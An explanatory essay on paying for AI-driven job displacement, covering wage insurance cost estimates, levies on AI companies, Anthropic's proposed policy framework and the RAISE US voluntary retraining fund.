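The US wage insurance program for workers who lost their jobs to trade pays half the gap between the old wage and a lower new one for up to two years. Workers qualify if they are 50 or older and their new job pays no more than $50,000 (Marketplace, 2024). *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a 2024 study of the program, found that it raised eligible workers' earnings over four years by more than $18,000, or 26 percent. They also found work sooner, and the extra tax and lower unemployment payments covered the program's cost. Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany found less encouraging results.

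For two decades, the economist Robert Litan has proposed extending this kind of insurance. Brainard, Warren and Litan (2005) called for a federal program partly because new technology and offshoring were making job-specific skills lose value faster. Litan's *Wage insurance* (2016) presented the idea as something both US parties could support. His *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (October 2026) adapts it to job losses from AI and estimates its cost.

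A rough calculation (not Litan's) shows what could make such a plan affordable. In the McKinsey model, 11 million Americans may need to change occupation over ten years, or 1.1 million a year. Suppose each of them loses $12,000 a year in pay, as the translator does, and the insurance replaces half of that for two years.

| People who change occupation each year | Yearly cost | Cost per US worker |
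|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | $7.2 billion | $45 |
| 1.1 million | $13.2 billion | $83 |
| 1.6 million | $19.2 billion | $120 |

Many of these people would find a job that pays as well as the old one, which would lower the cost. But some people who lose a job and stay in their occupation would also claim. The insurance costs little because it pays nothing toward courses or the months of study. It would help the translator most after retraining, during the poorly paid first years in a new occupation.

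AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* warns that AI could reduce the number of people paying into payroll-funded insurance just as more people need help. A post on the economics blog Overcoming Bias suggests a private alternative, in which a seller splits a $10,000 investment fund into two claims. One pays out if most people lose their jobs to automation by a set date, and the other pays out if they don't. If buyers think mass job loss has a 20 percent chance, a worker might pay about $2,000 for the first claim. The fund backs the payment, so no insurer has to find the money for everyone at once. However, a translator would collect nothing if AI replaced only translators.

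Marinescu (2025) argues in *Resilient by Design* that insurance suits a temporary rise in unemployment, while an income guarantee is better if jobs become permanently scarce. The think tank Third Way wants federal wage insurance and better unemployment benefits, arguing that retraining alone may not restore the income of mid- and late-career workers.

### Whether AI companies should pay

The case for charging AI companies resembles the case for making polluters pay. It rests on the claims that AI companies cause workers' losses, that they gain from the change, and that a government can charge them without slowing useful adoption of AI.

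Anthropic acknowledges that some displacement "may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology", but the losses are difficult to measure. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* cites research that has found no mass disruption so far, and notes that young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI began to fall immediately after ChatGPT's release. That seems too soon for AI to explain all of the decline, since few employers had adopted the tools by then. A charge that goes into a common fund doesn't require tracing each layoff to AI, but the government still has to decide how much to collect.

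Even a company that clearly causes a loss may not owe compensation. A supermarket doesn't pay the corner shop it drives out of business, because shoppers gain from lower prices. Similarly, part of the translator's lost pay becomes a saving for the agency's clients. This reasoning is weaker when the people who lose can't find similar work. The Argument describes research on telephone operators, which found that automation harmed the operators who had the jobs at the time but not later generations, who entered other occupations. Such harm is a good reason to help displaced workers, but it doesn't establish that the technology's maker should pay.

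Some AI companies gain when AI replaces workers, but their customers may gain much more. If the translation agency replaces the translator's $48,000 salary with a $2,000 annual subscription, the agency and its clients save $46,000 a year. Paying for the translator's retraining would take all of the AI company's revenue from that subscription for 30 years. A tax on profits would also apply to the agency, and the AI company would pay it only if it made a profit. Anthropic suggests another way to share future gains, by putting shares in AI companies into personal investment accounts that people could use for retraining. At 5 percent annual growth, a $5,000 deposit would take about 23 years to cover the translator's $15,000 in direct costs.

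The claim that a charge wouldn't slow useful adoption is the hardest to defend. Anthropic lists tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes), computing power and revenue as possible bases for a levy.

- A levy of $1 per million tokens adds 10 percent to a price of $10. If competition cuts the price to $1, the same levy doubles it.
- A levy on computing power gives companies a reason to use data centers in other countries.
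- A levy on revenue misses companies that build AI for their own use or run freely available models.

All of these charges would also tax a tool that helps accountants the same way as a system that replaced translators. AI companies could pass much of the charge on to customers, as employers pass on a payroll levy.

Supporters can reply that if only a limited number of people can retrain at once, somewhat slower adoption would keep more people in the workforce. Anthropic says it would support rules to manage the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10 percent, provided the rules applied to every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose its customers to the others.

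A government could also change its existing taxes. Employers pay payroll taxes on a worker but not on software, and Anthropic notes that US taxes on labor are much higher than on capital. The proposals that Brookings reviews include changes to keep the tax code from speeding up automation. Narrowing the gap between taxes on labor and capital would affect the agency that saved $46,000, and it wouldn't require a legal definition of AI. It could discourage useful investment, but it would at least treat all machines alike.

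Anthropic's proposals postpone any charge on AI companies. At around 5 percent unemployment, its framework calls for tax credits, training grants, investment accounts and government-funded wage insurance. Levies on AI use appear only as a possibility if unemployment exceeds historical peaks, and the company says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for that situation. It also says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share". Under this plan, taxpayers would pay for most of the early help, including nearly all the retraining.

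Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner examine several long-term scenarios for AI and recommend policies that would work in more than one. A tax on profits or capital income fits that advice better than a levy on AI use, because its revenue rises only if the gains from AI appear. AI companies' sales aren't tied to the number of people who could benefit from retraining, so it makes little sense to reserve a levy's proceeds for courses.

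### RAISE US, a voluntary fund

Some AI companies have started paying voluntarily. RAISE US, a nonprofit that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched in June 2026, began with more than $500 million and hopes to raise $1 billion. Its main partners include Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) notes that competing labs are paying to address harm that their own technology could cause.

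The group works mainly with states and large employers instead of the federal government, starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, according to Fortune (2026). States control much of the money for training, and their tax incentives affect whether companies retrain or dismiss workers. The Rockefeller Foundation's launch statement, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), lists plans to test wage insurance and to help companies move workers into new roles. Corporate donors don't fund the group's policy lab, which should make it easier for the lab to recommend measures the donors dislike, such as a levy.

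The fund is small compared with the need. It plans to spend the first $500 million over three to four years, according to the news site PYMNTS. That works out to $125 million to $167 million a year, a quarter to a third of what the main federal programs spend on training vouchers for adults. The full $500 million would retrain about 8,300 people in the translator's position. Holcomb has said that even $1 billion wouldn't be enough.

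A voluntary fund also has the same weakness as employer training, because companies that contribute nothing still benefit. Google and Meta, for example, aren't among the partners named in the launch statement. RAISE US could still be worth its cost if its trials show which kinds of help work, because states could then spend their much larger budgets better. The trials need comparison groups to show this.
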